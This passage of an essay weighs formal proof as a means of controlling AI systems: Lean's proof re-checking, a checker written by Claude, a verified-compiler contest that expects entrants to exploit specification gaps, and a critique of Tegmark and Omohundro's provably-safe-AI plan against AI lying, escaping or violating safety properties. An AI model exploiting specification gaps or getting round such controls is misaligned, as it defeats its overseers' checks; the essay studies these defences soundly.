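Lean now automates part of this work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check`, that exports a finished proof and checks it again inside a sandbox. A stricter mode also runs four other checkers, including con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. A bug in Lean's own compiler could still make con-leche fail, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect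 both.

A verified checker isn't beyond doubt either. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that someone could use a bug in a theorem prover to prove that the prover has no bugs. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a hidden flaw in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, but since a model wrote the proof, it makes sense to run independent checkers on it too.

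Paradigm has turned this procedure into a second contest. Anyone, including people who use AI agents, may submit a faster version of its verified compiler, but each submission must include a proof of the same correctness theorem. The compiler's output is almost three times as long as the ordinary Solidity compiler's, so there is plenty to improve. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiler accepts every valid program, so Paradigm uses hidden tests to measure both this and performance. It expects some contestants to exploit gaps in the specification. A self-modifying agent needs a similar setup, with a fixed theorem for safety and tests for usefulness.

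### The hope for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend proof-carrying code from packet filters to all powerful AI. Under their plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, with proofs that the programs meet requirements set by people with help from AI. The AI may not write the proof checker. Computer chips, drones and machines that make DNA would contain secure hardware that works only when given a valid proof. Further rules, called provable meta-contracts, would control who may change the requirements, for example by requiring a vote.

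The best argument for this plan is that it doesn't depend on the AI's intentions or intelligence. Even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem in a sound logic, and a small program can check its proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a Metamath proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. They also predicted that AI would soon automate the hardest part of the plan, writing the programs and proofs. The verified software of 2026 shows that this prediction was largely right, though many people could reasonably have doubted it in 2023.

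They go further and claim that this is the only path to safe control of very capable AI. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The first part is true in principle for an exact description of a finite machine, because checking every state would give a proof. But a property can have a proof that nobody will ever find, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Failing to find a proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an attack exists.

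A more serious objection is that nobody can formally state many of the policies. Tegmark and Omohundro want guarantees that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents biological weapons, but there is no formal definition of a lie. They respond that society could start with easier goals, such as computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials. That is a sensible place to start, but even this goal is less clear than it looks, because a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials. A computer could provably meet the goal and still let the thief in.

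Proofs about the physical world depend on a model of that world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. A proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and a design simple enough to prove safe might need impossible amounts of computing power. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of the problem by listing the search for limits on the error in physical models as an open task.

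How much this matters depends on the claim. Proving that a new virus design is harmless would require a reliable theory of how it affects every human body, which biologists don't have. A proof that a scaffold never opens a file outside `/work` needs an accurate description of a processor and an operating system. Engineers can test that description, and new physics is very unlikely to change it.

*On Controllability of AI* also quotes the suspicion that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries now make this look too pessimistic for ordinary software. It may be true of a model's weights, but a proof about a scaffold doesn't need to analyse them.

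Finally, proofs can create false confidence. A manager who hears that an agent is "formally verified" might remove the container, even though the proof covers only the `read_file` tool. To prevent this, developers should publish the exact theorem and its assumptions with every such claim, and keep the other protections in place. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly holds that in mathematics a Lean check is valuable evidence, but if AI wrote the code, someone has to run further tests before relying on it.

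The same post gives weak evidence for formal checking. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. If retractions had nothing to do with Lean, there would still be about a one in six chance that all three lacked it (0.55³ ≈ 0.17), and the chance is higher if one shared error caused all three.
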